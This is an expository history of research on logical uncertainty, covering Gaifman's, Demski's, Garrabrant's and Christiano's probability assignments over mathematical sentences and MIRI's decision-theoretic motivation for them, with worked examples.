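No program can compute coherent probabilities for the whole language of Peano arithmetic, but some coherent probabilities are computably approximable. This means that a program can produce a series of estimates for each sentence that converges to its probability, even if the program never gives a bound on the error. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of posts, credits Abram Demski with proposing a set of such probabilities in 2012. The remaining question was whether they could also meet something like the Gaifman condition.

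Demski and the mathematician Will Sawin answered it at a MIRI workshop in July 2013, and MIRI released their report in December 2014. Their result concerns Π₁ and Π₂ sentences. A Π₁ sentence has the form "every number passes this test", where the test is one a program can carry out. An example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A Π₂ sentence has the form "for every number m there is a number n such that the pair passes this test". An example is the twin prime conjecture, that for every m there is a larger n for which n and n + 2 are both prime.

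It seems reasonable that a reasoner who keeps checking instances of a true Π₁ sentence, and never finds an exception, should give it a probability that tends to 1. Sawin and Demski proved that coherent, computably approximable probabilities with this property give arbitrarily low values to some short, true Π₂ sentences.

A proof needs only a self-referring sentence like Gödel's. Suppose that the program's estimates converge to a probability P(A) for each sentence A, and that P(A) is 1 for every true Π₁ sentence.

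1. Construct a sentence G that is provably equivalent to the claim "for every time t there is a later time at which the program's estimate for G is below 1/100". One can check the estimate at any given time by running the program, so G is a Π₂ sentence.
2. Suppose that G is false. Then after some time T the estimate for G never drops below 1/100, so the value it settles on, P(G), is at least 1/100.
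3. The claim "after time T the estimate for G never drops below 1/100" is then a true Π₁ sentence, so it has probability 1. It implies that G is false. By monotonicity, "not G" also has probability 1, and P(G) is 0. This contradicts step 2.
4. So G is true. The estimate for G then drops below 1/100 again and again forever, and the value it settles on cannot be more than 1/100.

The same argument works for any other threshold. If G instead refers to all the thresholds 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it is still a Π₂ sentence, and its probability is exactly 0.

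The Gaifman condition requires a probability of 1 for every true Π₁ and Π₂ sentence, so no coherent probability assignment that satisfies it can be computably approximated. Gaifman and Snir's result about dogmatism and complexity does not obviously cover this case, since they assign probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic from the start, and no program can approximate such an assignment.

A reasoner that a computer could at least approximate must either keep a permanent doubt about some true Π₁ sentences, however many instances it has checked, or become nearly certain that some true Π₂ sentence is false. The permanent doubt seems the smaller fault, because a reasoner that gives a true sentence probability 0 would bet against it at any odds. Logical inductors, which MIRI's researchers introduced in 2016, do not meet the Gaifman condition either. It is hard to judge how much this matters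 for ordinary mathematics. The sentence G in the proof is about the program's own estimates, and the theorem does not imply that the twin prime conjecture or any other familiar Π₂ sentence would get a low probability.

### Laws within a finite set

All of this work treated the digit of pi as settled. In 2004, Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* considered a person who has not computed it. Gaifman proposed that someone with limited powers of deduction should obey the laws of probability only within the finite set of sentences she is working with. She need not account for logical relations that depend on sentences outside that set.

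By the rule of thumb for primes, the probability that an odd number about the size of 8,633 is prime is roughly 2/ln 8,633, or 0.22. Suppose a person's set contains "8,633 is prime", "8,633 is not prime", and the fact that exactly one of them is true. The laws require her probabilities for the first two to add up to 1, so she can assign them 0.22 and 0.78. The number is in fact 89 × 97, but that product isn't in her set, so the laws don't require her to lower the first probability to 0.

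Equivalent sentences can also have different probabilities. "8,633 is prime" is equivalent to "no number from 2 to 92 divides 8,633", because any composite number has a divisor greater than 1 but no larger than its square root, which here is just under 93. If the set contains both sentences but not the argument about square roots, she may give the first a probability of 0.22 and the second 0.3. Once she adds that argument's steps to the set, the two probabilities must be equal. If she also adds the multiplication 89 × 97 = 8,633 and the steps that connect it to the definition of a prime, both must be 0.

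A measure over models can't represent the earlier stages, since the two sentences are true in the same models of arithmetic. In that respect Gaifman's proposal is closer to Hacking's and Garber's than to his own 1964 work. It also sets a clearer limit than Good's amended axiom, which didn't specify how many of the equivalences a person has seen she must combine. In Gaifman's version, she must give the two ends of a chain of a thousand equivalences the same probability if every link is in the set. If one link is missing and the set doesn't connect the two ends in another way, she may treat them as unrelated.

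However, a good boundary depends on a good choice of set, and the laws don't determine which sentences to include. A person could avoid an inconvenient proof by leaving one of its lines out of the set. She might use Good's type 2 rationality to decide when a larger set is worth the effort, but she would have to rely on the probabilities she already has.

The laws also don't determine how she should revise her probabilities when the set grows. When the argument about square roots is added, she could assign both sentences 0.22, 0.3, or some other number. Conditioning alone can't determine the choice, because her old probabilities didn't cover the new steps.

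Gaifman's laws also don't fix the starting values. Under them, as under Garber's rule, a probability of 0.9 that a digit of pi is 7 is as acceptable as 1/10. The figure of 0.22 for 8,633 came from counting primes among numbers of similar size, and the laws don't require her to use that count.

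## How logical uncertainty became a research problem at MIRI

Gaifman's 2004 proposal allowed a person to doubt that 8,633 is composite but did not specify how strongly. MIRI's researchers came to that question from decision theory, the study of what makes a choice a good one. They wanted to describe a computer program that has access to its own code and still chooses well. Such a program has to work out what would happen if it gave each of its possible outputs. It will give only one of them, and the claim that it gives any other is mathematically false, like a wrong claim about a digit of pi.

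### An agent that knows its own program

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrate the difficulty with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose a deterministic program plays against an exact copy of itself. Neither can influence the other, so ordinary causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends defecting. But the copy will certainly make the same move, so the program should compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection. One of these outcomes is logically impossible, and the program doesn't yet know which. The comparison is even harder if the opponent runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or makes the same move only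 98% of the time.

Ordinary implication doesn't work for this. Suppose a program will take a $10 note and leave a $20 one. A false premise implies anything, so "if the program takes the $20 note, it gets nothing" is a theorem. A program that compared its options using such theorems might leave the $20 note because of this one.

The discussion began on the forum LessWrong in 2009. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that became MIRI, had often mentioned a "timeless decision theory" without publishing it. His post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) outlined the theory and opened by quoting Wei Dai's complaint that Yudkowsky had not said earlier that it "mainly had to do with logical uncertainty". Dai had been posting to mailing lists since 1994 (*Timeline of Wei Dai publications*) and had just published his own theory on LessWrong.

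In Dai's theory, later named updateless decision theory, a program S receives an input containing its memories and observations and returns an output. The world is another program, or several, containing S. For each possible output, S estimates how those programs would run if it returned that output, then returns the one with the highest expected utility. Any part of the world that calls S receives this output. The choice also determines the output of any other program that always returns the same output as S, even one that never calls S.

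S can't trace all these effects, because it isn't logically omniscient. Dai therefore assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would supply probabilities for them. He said that nobody knew how to build it, and he called the rule of maximising expected utility over such probabilities a placeholder. His decision theory depended on a theory of logical uncertainty that did not exist.

### A bet on a digit of pi

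Dai's first example was a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts choices reliably, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, an agent that pays loses $100. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average.

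The two most common decision theories recommend refusing, though an agent that followed either of them would have agreed to pay if asked beforehand. The agent would therefore have a reason to rewrite its own code before meeting Omega. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, describes such rewriting as risky in an advanced AI. Dai's agent doesn't need to rewrite itself, because it doesn't revise its probabilities after seeing tails. It chooses the output that is best across both results of the toss, so it pays.

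Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, then replaced the coin with a digit of pi:

1. Before computing the 10,000th decimal digit, the agent gives "even" and "odd" a probability of 1/2 each. Omega will ask for $100 if the digit is even. If it is odd, Omega will pay $10,000, provided that the agent would have paid had it been even.
2. By these probabilities, a policy of paying is worth $4,950, as before.
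3. The digit is 8, and Omega asks for the money.
4. With the coin, heads could have come up. The digit could never have been odd, so an agent that pays does so for the sake of a case it now knows to be contradictory.

According to Nesov, the agent cannot win both ways by computing the digit and paying only if it is odd. If the digit is even, the agent keeps its $100. If it is odd, Omega runs the agent's code to see what the agent would do, but first alters the part that computes the digit so that it reports an even one. The altered program refuses to pay, so the agent gets nothing. Unaltered, the code would compute an odd digit and pay, and Omega would hand over the $10,000.

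A critic asked whether the agent should also pay if the "coin" were the claim that 0 is even. If the agent shouldn't pay, it was unclear why a digit of pi should be treated differently, since the agent can compute that too. If it should, Omega would have to work out what a program would do if 0 were odd, and that question may have no answer. Nesov replied that knowledge of one remote digit is confined to an identifiable part of a program, whereas the evenness of small numbers affects the whole program, so changing it would mean altering far more. That is only a difference of degree, and it gives Omega no rule for making the change.

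A contributor writing as cousin_it made the problem harder to dismiss in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012). Suppose an AI has to write a successor that will meet Omega. The AI can't compute the digit, but the successor can. The AI only has to decide whether the successor will pay, and choosing "yes" is a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that bets on mathematics at all, and gives the two cases equal odds, will take the bet and write a successor that pays even when it is as obvious to the successor that the digit is even as that 2+2=4. cousin_it found this startling but saw no way to avoid it. The AI seemed to need a "logical prior", a set of starting probabilities for mathematical statements that would keep guiding its choices however much it later computed.

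One reader objected to the set-up, arguing that if the digit is in fact odd, an agent that checks it will find that it is odd, so nothing determines what the agent would have done after finding it even. Another discussion led to a rule based on proof length. Under this rule, Omega should conclude that the agent would pay if the false premise "the digit is even" leads to "the agent pays" by a shorter proof than to "the agent refuses". But some digits might have very short proofs, and the rule could then penalise an agent that could not make its own behaviour easier to prove.

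### The workshops of 2013

The institute took the name MIRI in 2013 and began holding regular research workshops. Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, brought an idea about self-reference to one of them and worked it out there with Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced their paper, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, and called it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth. Christiano lectured on it at Harvard that October (MIRI, *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth*, 2013).

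The paper replaces truth with probability and adds a symbol to the language for P, the function that assigns probabilities to the language's own sentences. Nate Soares, in his *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* (2013), explains why P cannot assign probability 1 to every true statement of its own exact values. If it did, a sentence that asserts "my probability is below 1" would have a probability below 1 exactly when its probability was 1. The paper therefore uses a slightly weaker requirement, that whenever P(A) lies strictly between two fractions, P assigns probability 1 to the sentence stating that it does. The sentence "my probability is below 1/2" then gets a probability of exactly 1/2. For any distance, however small, P can assign probability 1 to the statement that this value lies within that distance of 1/2, but not to the statement that it equals 1/2.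 A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a P exists but doesn't show how to compute it. P also cannot assign probability 1 to the general statement that it meets the requirement.

The result removes an obstacle for a program that reasons about its own beliefs, but it does not help a program that has not finished its calculations. P is coherent, so it already assigns probability 0 or 1 to every statement about a digit of pi. Other researchers took up self-reference in *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, which grew out of discussions at a workshop in Seattle and examined sentences like "this sentence is probably true".

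A workshop in September 2013 returned to the bet on pi. The participants wanted an agent that pays Omega but still computes the digit when someone offers a plain bet on it. In a plain bet with the same stakes, computing the digit first raises the agent's expected gain from $4,950 to $5,000, because the agent then accepts only if the digit is odd. Against Omega, an agent that computes first and refuses to pay if the digit is even can expect nothing, because Omega rewards only agents that would have paid.

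*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), also by cousin_it, describes three attempts at a suitable prior, most of them his and Christiano's. The first built up theories one axiom at a time and checked only that no short proof reached a contradiction. It got stuck because a theory can pass this check and still yield a short contradiction whether one adds a new axiom or its negation. The second scored each theory by its chance of meeting a randomly chosen requirement of consistency. A statement A then led to B if the best theory containing both scored as high as the best theory containing A. By this definition, Peano arithmetic led both to the statement that it is consistent and to the statement that it is inconsistent, since one can add either to the axioms without contradiction.

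The third attempt seemed to work. The agent draws proofs at random, with shorter proofs more likely. To judge an action, it looks at valid proofs that start from the assumption that it takes that action and end with a claim about its utility. Suppose each extra step halves a proof's chance of selection. A natural proof that taking the $20 note yields $20 might have 10 steps. A proof that taking it yields nothing, of the kind cousin_it called "spurious", might have 30, because it has to simulate the whole program first to show that the program leaves the note alone. The natural proof then gets 2^20, or about a million, times the weight.

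The method also works within an inconsistent theory, so an agent can reason from "the digit is even" and from "the digit is odd" and weigh the results. To also get the plain bet right, the notes use another of Dai's ideas, that the agent should choose which program to run next instead of choosing an answer directly. But the method takes the weights on the theories as an input, as Good's black box did with personal probabilities.

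### The agenda and its impossible possibilities

By the end of 2014, MIRI had made logical uncertainty part of a formal research programme. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda starts from the prospect of AI systems that reason better than people. They argue that testing such a system would not be enough, since it might find strategies its designers never considered. They mention a search program that was meant to make an electronic oscillator but instead turned its circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

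MIRI's researchers wanted an account of what good reasoning is, even if no machine could carry it out in full, and they compared this goal to the early theory of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not dictate the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible continuations. The tree is far too large to search, but it would be hard to explain why a practical shortcut works without the idea of that tree.

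The agenda treats logical uncertainty as one of four topics in the design of reliable agents. Soares and Fallenstein expected almost all of a very capable system's reasoning to involve it, because the system would have to judge plans and software whose consequences it could not fully work out. That software could include improved versions of the system itself. If the system could predict everything its successor would do, the successor would not be any smarter.

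In January 2015 MIRI released a separate report on logical uncertainty, *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, which mostly surveys the field. It starts with a reasoner who knows a program but not its output. In the online discussion, Soares gave the example of a short program that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers, using fewer than 10^100 symbols. The program will output either that it found a proof or that it did not. One of these outputs is logically impossible, so anyone unsure which to expect is giving weight to an impossible case. The report uses the phrase "impossible possibilities", which one reader thought was an oxymoron.

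The report raises the questions of what these possibilities are and what prior probability they should get. In the agenda's answer to the first question, a possibility for a reasoner without limits is a completion of the axioms, as in Gaifman's theory, so that reasoner cannot be uncertain about the Riemann program. For a limited reasoner, a possibility is any assignment of truth values to sentences that looks consistent so far, and the reasoner discards it on finding a contradiction.

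Suppose that three programs F, G and H each print one number. An assignment might make "F and G print the same number" and "G and H print the same number" true, and "F and H print the same number" false. The reasoner keeps this assignment until its search for contradictions considers the three statements together. If the reasoner is a program, one can say exactly when that happens. Good's amended axiom allowed no such delay. The definition still doesn't determine how much weight each remaining assignment should get. The report examines several candidate priors, and according to the agenda, none of the existing ones is fully satisfactory.

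### Who had read whom

A limited reasoner's impossible possibilities closely resemble Hacking's personally possible cases, and an agent that must decide whether to compute a digit faces the problem Savage raised in 1967. Despite these similarities, the record does not clearly show that MIRI's researchers had learned from both men.

The older literature was known on LessWrong. Around the end of 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, posted a draft list of research questions, *open problems related to the singularity draft 1*, which he later developed into *So You Want to Save the World*. Under the question of how an ideal theory would handle logical uncertainty, the comments list 31 possibly relevant works, including Good's *Dynamic Probability* and papers by Hacking (1967), Garber (1983), Lipman (1999) and Gaifman (2004). A participant whose account is now anonymous added a reading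 list of eight works in order of importance and credited Dai's "list of resources" with prompting the search behind it. Lipman came seventh and Hacking eighth, while Good, Garber and Gaifman did not appear.

Another LessWrong list, from October 2014, praised how Garber and Gaifman framed the problem, though its compiler complained that Gaifman never worked through an example. The list did not mention Good, Hacking or Lipman.

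The technical documents draw on a different tradition. In its section on logical uncertainty, the agenda traces the study of probabilities on sentences to Łoś in 1955 and Gaifman in 1964, then cites Hutter and his colleagues, Demski, Christiano and others. It also cites Gaifman's 2004 paper for the claim that almost all practical reasoning involves logical uncertainty. The introduction to the 2015 report gives much the same history. When a reader asked about the field's credentials, Soares traced it to Boole and Bernoulli, again without mentioning Good or Hacking. The agenda does cite Good, but for his 1965 suggestion that self-improving machines could set off an "intelligence explosion".

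When asked about the book in which Russell and Wefald developed their theory of costly computation, the work closest to Good's type 2 rationality, Soares said he knew of it but had not read it. The citations therefore establish only a debt to the logicians. The similarity to Good and Hacking could be a rediscovery, or their ideas could have reached the workshops through Dai and the forum, and the surviving lists don't show which. *Logical Induction* did cite Hacking in 2016.

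### Doubts about relevance

One early worry was that the work might help the wrong people. In the discussion of Muehlhauser's draft, a participant conceded that solving several of the problems needed for a safe AI would also make an unsafe one more likely. To address this, the agenda concentrated on tools that would be useful for aligned systems in particular, meaning systems that reliably pursue beneficial goals. Logical uncertainty does not fit this restriction well because, according to the agenda, nearly all reasoning by a capable machine would involve it.

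In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess three MIRI papers, two of them on logical uncertainty. Soares replied point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). One reviewer expected real AI systems to rely on heuristics and to use logic only where it helped, so that puzzles about proof would not arise. Soares agreed that practical systems would almost certainly not be built on logic, but wrote that researchers used logical sentences because mathematics had no better tool for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7". He added that if heuristics approximate something that would not work, they probably won't work well either. That holds for heuristics that approximate an ideal, but others can succeed by trial and error without approximating any ideal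 a theorist could write down.

Another reviewer cared more about whether a system behaves reasonably with the computing time it has than about how it behaves as that time goes to infinity. The reviewer's example of the research the field needed was a simple modification that stopped a popular learning algorithm from systematically overestimating how well it would do. Soares thought such work was valuable, but he believed plenty of other people were ready to do it and wanted MIRI to work on problems that established methods did not fit.

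A reviewer also questioned the original motive, accepting that a theory of counterfactuals would help with logical uncertainty but doubting that a theory of logical uncertainty would help with counterfactuals. Soares replied by returning to the example of the two copies in the prisoner's dilemma. To reason that if one copy cooperates, so does the other, an agent must assign probabilities to both "my function outputs cooperate" and its negation, one of which is impossible. This shows that such an agent needs to be uncertain about mathematics, but not that it could use a good theory of that uncertainty to determine which counterfactuals to trust.

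Soares traced most of the disagreement to two other questions. He thought it would be very hard to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he thought basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI people built first. He guessed that Open Philanthropy's advisers were less convinced of both claims.

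## Priors built by completing a theory at random

MIRI's agenda treated the completions of the axioms as the possibilities for a reasoner without limits, but left open how much weight each completion should get. Abram Demski, a researcher at the University of Southern California, had proposed an answer in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012). He built a completion at random, one sentence at a time, and defined a sentence's probability as the chance that it ends up in the completion.

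Demski modeled his prior on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which feeds random bits into a universal computer and defines a sequence's probability as the chance that the output begins with it. Solomonoff's theory doesn't enforce logical relations between sentences. If bit n of the output recorded whether sentence n is true, a predictor given some true sentences would still assign some probability to the negations of their consequences. Demski therefore built logic into the random process itself.

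### Drawing sentences

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Start with the axioms, if there are any.
2. Draw a sentence at random. A simple grammar picks each symbol with a fixed probability, so short sentences come up more often than long ones.
3. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with everything kept so far. Otherwise discard it.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue forever.

Every sentence comes up repeatedly, so the process eventually keeps either the sentence or its negation. Demski proved that the resulting probabilities are coherent. A provable sentence can never contradict what the process has kept, so the process keeps it the first time it comes up, and its probability is 1. If A implies B, a process that has kept A can never keep "not B", so it eventually keeps B, and P(B) is at least P(A). If A and B are mutually exclusive, the process can't keep both, and once it has kept "A or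 B" it can't reject both, so P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

For example, suppose there are two basic sentences, a and b, with the axiom "a implies b", and we draw only from a, not-a, b and not-b, with equal weights. The first draw is always consistent with the axiom. If it is a, the axiom forces b, and if it is not-b, the axiom forces not-a. If it is not-a or b, the other basic sentence is still undecided, and that sentence and its negation are equally likely to be drawn first.

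| First sentence kept | Chance | a and b both true | Only b true | Both false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| not-a | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| b | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| not-b | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Total | 1 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

So P(a) = 3/8 and P(b) = 3/8 + 1/4 = 5/8. The weights of the three cases sum to 1, the case that the axiom forbids has weight 0, and P(a) ≤ P(b), as coherence requires.

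These numbers depend on choices that logic does not settle. If b were a longer sentence, so that b and not-b each came up half as often as a and not-a, P(a) would be 5/12 and P(b) 2/3. A reasoner who starts with the implication as an axiom can also end up with different probabilities from one who learns it as evidence, although both are coherent. Without the axiom, the same draws give each of the four combinations of truth values a weight of 1/4. Conditioning on "a implies b" then rules out a with not-b and leaves 1/3 for each of the others, so P(a) is 1/3 and P(b) is 2/3.

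Any sentence that is consistent with the axioms has some chance of coming up first, so the prior is non-dogmatic. It gives some probability to "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", so it can't meet the Gaifman condition. Demski pointed out that the probability of a general law need not rise to 1 as a reasoner checks more instances. He and Sawin showed a year later that no coherent prior that a program can approximate avoids this problem for all laws.

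### Approximating an undecidable test

Step 3 requires checking whether a set of sentences is consistent, which no program can always do. But a program can find any contradiction that exists by searching through all possible proofs, and Demski's approximation relies on this. To estimate the probability of A, the program draws sentences until A or its negation comes up. After each draw, it searches for a contradiction for a fixed time t, and if it finds one, it drops the latest sentence. It then records whether it ended with A or not-A, increases t, and starts again with an empty list. Its estimate is the fraction of runs that ended with A.

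Early runs may contain contradictions that the program missed. But each contradiction takes only a finite time to find, so flawed runs become rarer as t grows, and the fraction converges to P(A).

In the small case, suppose the program can immediately detect a contradiction between a sentence and its negation, but for the first 100 runs does not have time to derive one from a, not-b and the axiom. It treats a and b as unrelated in those runs, so about 50 of them end with a. In later runs it finds the contradiction, and 3/8 of them end with a. Its estimate is about 0.388 after 1,000 runs and about 0.376 after 10,000, but the program never indicates when the early errors have stopped mattering.

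Demski thought that such an approximation had some merit as an account of limited reasoners. He used Gaifman's example of Marin Mersenne, the seventeenth-century mathematician who wrongly believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime. Together with Mersenne's other beliefs about multiplication, this implies that 0 = 1. Until the program finds the contradiction, it treats "2^67 − 1 is prime" like an undecidable sentence, whose probability depends on how well it fits the connections found so far. Similarly, a general law whose proof is too long to find should still tend to become more probable as the program confirms instances. Demski added that he could not make this precise without further assumptions about the approximation.

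### Garrabrant's worst-case score

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked on the same problem in 2013 without knowing about Demski's paper. In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, he recalls describing his idea that December to Demski, whom he knew from a local LessWrong meetup. Demski replied that the proposal was either wrong or equivalent to his own.

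Garrabrant wrote up the proposal in June 2014 and later reposted it as *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score*. It scores each assignment of probabilities to sentences. A sentence with probability p contributes log₂ p if it is true and log₂(1 − p) if it is false, multiplied by a weight. The weights shrink with sentence length and add up to 1. The score cannot exceed 0, and assigning 1/2 to every sentence scores −1 whatever is true. Garrabrant's prior is the assignment whose lowest score across all models of the axioms is as high as possible.

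In the earlier example with the axiom "a implies b", if the sentences a, b, and "b and not a" have equal weight in the score, the best probabilities for them are 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3. In each of the three possible cases, two of the sentences then contribute log₂(2/3) and one contributes log₂(1/3), for an average of about −0.92, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing one case over another. Demski's procedure gave the same sentences probabilities of 3/8, 5/8 and 1/4, which score about −0.84 if a and b are both true or both false, but −1.12 if only b is true.

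Garrabrant proved that there is always exactly one best choice and that it is coherent. Incoherent probabilities cannot be the best choice, because shifting them can improve the score by the same amount in every model. No change to coherent probabilities can do this, so the largest improvement available in all models at once measures incoherence. If someone gives a sentence and its negation 0.6 each, with the two weighted equally, changing both to 0.5 improves the score by about 0.03 whether the sentence is true or false. The measure has the same limitation as the rates of incoherence that Seidenfeld and his colleagues proposed, since calculating it requires knowing which models exist, and hence which sentences are provable.

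It was not clear that any program could approximate this prior. Garrabrant described a candidate in *Worst Case Bayes Open Problems*. The program assigns every sentence a probability of 1/2, then runs a theorem prover. Whenever the prover shows that exactly one sentence on some list is true, the program adjusts their probabilities, if necessary, to add up to 1, in the only way that keeps the score equal in all models. Garrabrant could not prove that the process converged to his prior, or that it converged at all.

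He and Demski spent months trying to prove it, and in April 2014 they started a local research group on the subject. They gave up on the proposal before visiting MIRI in August, because they realised that an observation could sometimes drastically lower a statement's probability when it should not. The proposal had an elegant definition and a proof of coherence, but these did not show that its probabilities would respond sensibly to new information. Garrabrant came to agree with Demski that the 2012 prior was better.

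### Christiano's pairwise probabilities

Paul Christiano started from what a computer could feasibly store in his report *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*, which MIRI released in June 2014. The main difficulty was relaxing the requirement of logical consistency enough for a limited reasoner to meet it, without losing useful inferences. Christiano also used the framework to explain how physical observations can be evidence about mathematics. He treated a mathematical theory as a hidden structure that constrains what people observe.

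One section of the report describes a reasoner that keeps a list of sentences, which can grow or shrink. It stores the probability that each sentence is true and the probability that both sentences in each pair are true. For 100 sentences, that takes 5,050 numbers, while storing a probability for every combination of truth values would take about 10^30.

The matrix formed by the stored numbers must satisfy a condition. If the list includes a tautology, the condition implies that no variance computed from the numbers can be negative. Suppose that three sentences have a probability of 1/2 each, and that no two of them can be true together. The probabilities of any two are coherent, but all three add up to 1.5. Let N be the number of these sentences that are true. The averages of N and N² are both 1.5, because the stored pairs allow N to be only 0 or 1. The variance would be 1.5 − 1.5² = −0.75,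 so the program can reject the numbers without listing the combinations of truth values. The check takes little computation because it is incomplete, and some incoherent numbers pass it.

Updating is harder, because when the program learns that one sentence is true, it needs new probabilities for all the pairs, and these depend on the probabilities of triples, which it has not stored. Christiano suggested a way to fill them in, but it does not agree with the usual formula for conditional probability. *A tractable interpretable formulation of approximate conditioning for pairwise specified probability distributions*, a post from a later MIRI workshop, proposed a repair that restores the formula when the program learns a single sentence. The repair treats truth values as ordinary numbers with a bell-shaped distribution, and it can fail badly when the program learns two sentences. For example,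 if three sentences each have a probability of 1/3 and any two are very unlikely to both be true, the program is almost certain that the three truth values add up to 1. If it then learns that the first two sentences are true, it gives the third a probability of about −1.

### Coherent in the limit, arbitrary before it

Demski's approximation has limit coherence, meaning its probabilities converge to coherent ones as time goes to infinity. Garrabrant had hoped to prove the same of his theorem-prover procedure. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) argued that limit coherence is too weak to be useful for a reasoner who has not finished calculating.

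They used the example of a program f that takes a number n and prints 0, prints 1, or runs forever. Until the program halts, a reasoner could assign a probability of 100% to both "f(n) prints 0" and "f(n) prints 1". It could then change the false one to 0%. If it does this for every program, its probabilities may be coherent in the limit. In the meantime, it would pay $2 for a pair of tickets, one on each claim, that can never return more than $1 in total. Anyone can see this mistake without running f.

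Demski's approach in effect required a reasoner at stage n to be certain of every theorem with a proof of length n or less. Garrabrant and colleagues pointed out that the reasoner could still assign a sentence any probability until it reached the sentence's proof. Their motivating case was someone who wants to know which of two sorting programs will be faster on a set of data, without spending the time to run both. Coherence in the limit affects her probabilities only after she has stopped needing them.

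### Inductive coherence

Garrabrant defined a stronger property at a MIRI summer programme in July 2015 and called it uniform coherence. The 2016 paper renamed it inductive coherence. Its conditions apply to sequences of sentences instead of to one sentence at a time. A sequence counts as quickly computable if some program writes the nth sentence within a time that is polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ steps. Let Pₙ(A) be the probability of A at stage n of the reasoner's work. The reasoner is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

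1. The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
2. If A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on are quickly computable, and each provably implies the next, then Pₙ(Aₙ) converges.
3. If three sequences are quickly computable, and for every n it is provable that exactly one of Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ is true, then Pₙ(Aₙ) + Pₙ(Bₙ) + Pₙ(Cₙ) tends to 1.

In each condition, the sentence changes with the stage. The reasoner must respect the pattern at stage n even if the proofs grow so fast that it is still far from proving anything about the nth case.

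For the program f, let Aₙ be "f(n) prints 0", Bₙ "f(n) prints 1", and Cₙ "f(n) does neither". Exactly one of these is true for each n, so by the third condition their probabilities add up to nearly 1 at late stages. Aₙ and Bₙ can then no longer both have probabilities close to 1, even if f(n) would take centuries to run. If every Aₙ is a theorem, replacing Bₙ and Cₙ with contradictions shows that Pₙ(Aₙ) tends to 1. So if a fast method generates true statements about slow computations, the reasoner eventually assigns each new statement a probability near 1 before it can check it.

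The second condition covers sentences that get steadily weaker. For an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, let Bₙ now be "at least one of the first n even numbers above 2 is not the sum of two primes". Each Bₙ implies the next, so Pₙ(Bₙ) converges to some number p, which the condition does not specify.

Together, the conditions also constrain infinite sequences of mutually exclusive sentences. Let Aₙ be "the nth even number above 2 is the first that is not the sum of two primes". At most one Aₙ can be true. For every n, exactly one of the following holds: the first exception comes before the nth number, it is the nth number, or there is none among the first n. The probability of the first case tends to p and that of the last tends to 1 − p, so by the third condition the probability of the middle case, Pₙ(Aₙ), tends to 0. A coherent reasoner would also have to give mutually exclusive sentences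 probabilities that tend to 0, because they can't add up to more than 1. An inductively coherent reasoner does so at the stages when it considers the sentences, without first proving that they exclude each other.

Limit coherence follows as a special case. A program that outputs the same sentence forever runs quickly, so the conditions apply to every fixed sentence, and the sentence's probability must converge to a coherent value.

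### Drawing programs instead of sentences

When Garrabrant posted the definition in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Uniform Coherence 2*, he did not know whether any program could satisfy it. A couple of months later, Benya Fallenstein of MIRI found that one she had developed with Demski and Garrabrant in 2014 did. It modified Demski's prior to draw random programs instead of random sentences. Each random program writes a possibly infinite list of sentences. If the whole list is consistent with the sentences kept so far, the process keeps all of it. Otherwise, it discards the whole list.

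One advantage of the modified prior is that it gives Peano arithmetic as a whole a positive probability even if it starts from no axioms, because a single short program can write out all of the theory's infinitely many axioms.

The same feature explains the result about patterns. Suppose a 30-bit program writes "exactly one of Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ is true" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each of these statements is a theorem. At stage n the approximation draws 2ⁿ programs, each with a 1 in 2^30 chance of being this one. The chance that it has drawn the program is about 0.1% at stage 20 and 63% at stage 30, and by stage 35 it has almost certainly drawn it. The process can reject the program only if something it kept earlier contradicts these theorems. Anything that contradicts them is inconsistent with the axioms, and given enough time, the process will already have thrown it out. So it comes to accept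 the program's entire list, including the statement for the current n, whose proof may be far too long to find.

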